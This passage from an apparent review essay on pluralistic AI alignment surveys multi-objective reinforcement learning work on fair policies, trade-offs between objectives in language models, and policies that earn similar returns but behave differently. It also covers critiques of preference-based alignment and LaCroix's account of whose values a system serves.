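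Fairness over many deliveries is easier to achieve than fairness within each one. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot that should achieve high average Nash welfare, with welfare calculated separately for each run. They show that finding even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to list every state. Their practical method outperformed both policies trained on linear weights and mixtures of those policies. A group that cares about fairness within each delivery may therefore need a policy outside a set built from linear weights.

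A group that can agree on a rule before training may not need a set of policies. *FairDICE* (2025) learns one welfare-maximising policy from fixed recordings, without anybody supplying weights. On tasks with two objectives, it matched or beat the best Nash welfare that researchers found by trying many weights on existing adjustable policies. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026) instead leaves the judgement to a teacher, whose comparisons reflect overall welfare, though the teachers in the experiments were programs. A policy set is more useful when a group can't agree on a rule in advance, because its members can see which policy each rule would choose.

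### Trade-offs in language models

Researchers working on language models have the same aim, but their methods mostly learn from comparisons between answers and start from named objectives such as helpfulness and honesty. They are interested partly because standard alignment training tends to make a model's opinions less varied. Sorensen and colleagues took several models from 2024 and earlier and compared them with survey respondents, both before and after the models had this training. In most cases the training moved the models further from the respondents. For Google's Gemma and respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 would mean identical answers.

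Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, ask when people need a choice of trade-offs. If one model can do better on two objectives at once, there is no reason to make users choose between them. Tsoi and Dönmez trained a separate model for each weighting of two objectives, and tried to predict conflicts with two measurements that take little compute. One is how often the two objectives favour different answers in the training data. The other is whether answers from the starting model that score well on one objective also score well on the other.

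With ratings from people, the predictions worked well for the clearest cases. Ratings of helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 3% of pairs, and every model improved both qualities. Ratings of helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77% of pairs, and the settings that made answers shorter also made them less helpful, so users would have had to choose between the two.

The predictions failed with ratings from GPT-4. Helpfulness ratings conflicted with those for honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on fewer than 20% of pairs, yet every model got worse on the second objective. Much of this apparent conflict seems to have come from long, repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez prevented the repetition, the scores on both objectives rose. Without this check, a designer might have offered users an unnecessary choice between helpfulness and honesty.

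Tsoi and Dönmez also looked for a way to serve new weightings without more training. They trained models at six weights, then tried to match models trained directly at five others. They tried using the nearest existing model, and also blending the parameters of the two neighbouring models, for example averaging models trained at 0.2 and 0.4 to approximate one trained at 0.3. Both approaches helped, but neither consistently matched direct training. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were several years old, so current ones may behave differently.

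The 2026 position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* argues that this kind of control should be a central goal of pluralistic alignment. It argues that because retraining a large model for every set of priorities is infeasible, training should produce reusable representations of the objectives and the safety limits, and people should set the balance when they use the system. The paper separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. MOCI tries to learn a similar separation from behaviour, but it cannot always distinguish a rule from a strong dislike. For a system with millions of users, somebody would have to decide which values users can give less weight, and the users may disagree about that as well.

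### Similar returns, different behaviour

Anyone who chooses from a policy set usually sees only the returns. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, show that this can be misleading, because policies with nearly the same returns may act very differently. They modified Deep Sea Treasure so that some treasures are to the left of the submarine and others to the right. Two policies can then take almost the same time to reach treasures of almost the same value while travelling in opposite directions. The direction would matter to a captain if the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country.

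To find such pairs automatically, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy and train a network to convert each run into a short list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gets similar numbers. They then check whether policies that are neighbours on the Pareto front are also neighbours in behaviour, using two scores for which 1 means a perfect match. The scores were 0.51 and 0.47 in the left–right task, and 0.99 and 1.00 in a version where returns and behaviour change together.

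The method also found differences in a harder task, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward. The two scores for the task's 160 policies were about 0.95, so neighbours usually behaved alike. But in one pair with similar returns, one policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. In another task, with a running robot, the flagged differences were too subtle for people to notice on video.

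*Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports something similar for language models that make decisions for organisations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process followed the organisation's.

These findings expose a weakness in methods that copy people by matching their returns, as Abbeel and Ng's does. The copy can match a demonstrator on every listed objective and still do something the demonstrator would never do. Mone and colleagues don't claim to know which differences matter, since that depends on the people involved, but their tool could help designers ask them. A designer could show residents two deliveries with the same speed and safety, and if the residents strongly prefer one, the list of objectives is probably incomplete. This test would take little effort with any of the methods in the table that produce several policies.

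### Values that preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target, however many of them a system can represent, because they fail to capture the content of people's values. A resident who prefers B to A may be afraid of collisions, or may think that a robot owes some courtesy to the people it passes. Both reasons give the same ranking today, but they would lead to different choices if the robot became harmless and remained rude.

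They also object that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A policy set doesn't either. If someone wants a robot that inconveniences a neighbour, and inconvenience is one of the objectives, the set may well contain a policy for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. The delivery robot would do what a good courier in this building does, which might not match any resident's preferred policy.

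One reply is that the newer methods already record more than a ranking. In SVSL-P, people say which option serves each named value, MOCI searches for shared rules, and Drago and colleagues let people say that they can't compare two options. This answers part of the objection, since a reward for safety separates safety from speed. But the reward doesn't record why someone cares about safety, so a designer would have to ask.

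Another reply is that negotiators need to know what they would give up by adopting a standard. If the residents consider requiring a safety return of at least 7, the policy set shows that this rules out A and that the fastest remaining choice is B. Demonstrations can also include people who are uncomfortable speaking at meetings. On this view, a policy set is good evidence for a negotiation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is mainly against replacing negotiation with it. A confident minority can also dominate a negotiation, just as a majority can dominate a vote.

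### Whose values the demonstrations represent

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that asking whether a system is aligned makes sense only once we say for whom. LaCroix borrows the term *principal* from economics, meaning someone who delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise because the objectives are wrong, because people can't see what the system is doing, or because the system serves some principals at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others and may make them worse. For example, including more people makes the objectives harder to define.

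LaCroix distinguishes those who build, sell, regulate or use a system from those whom it affects. The groups overlap, but demonstrators will usually come from the first. In the robot's building, the residents demonstrate deliveries, but the cleaner who works in the corridors and the children from next door do not. The learned rewards reflect the interests of the cleaner and the children only to the extent that the residents care about them. Inferring the residents' altruism levels could show how much they care, but the robot would still learn the cleaner's wishes only through the residents.

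LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people, because those people will disagree more and understand the systems less. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim rather than a theorem, and concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. Institutions have to decide how to set objectives, evaluate systems, and let the people affected challenge the results.

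Technical researchers can accept most of this, and LaCroix presents the argument as a complement to their work. Their best reply is that a policy set makes a challenge easier to act on. If the cleaner complains that the robot is too fast under policy A, the building's manager can switch it to B the same afternoon, whereas a system with one fixed policy would need retraining. Switching works if the complaint is about speed or safety. If the cleaner objects that the robot leaves tracks on wet floors, no setting will help until someone adds clean floors to the objectives. In either case, the manager has to be willing to listen, or someone has to be able to make the manager listen.
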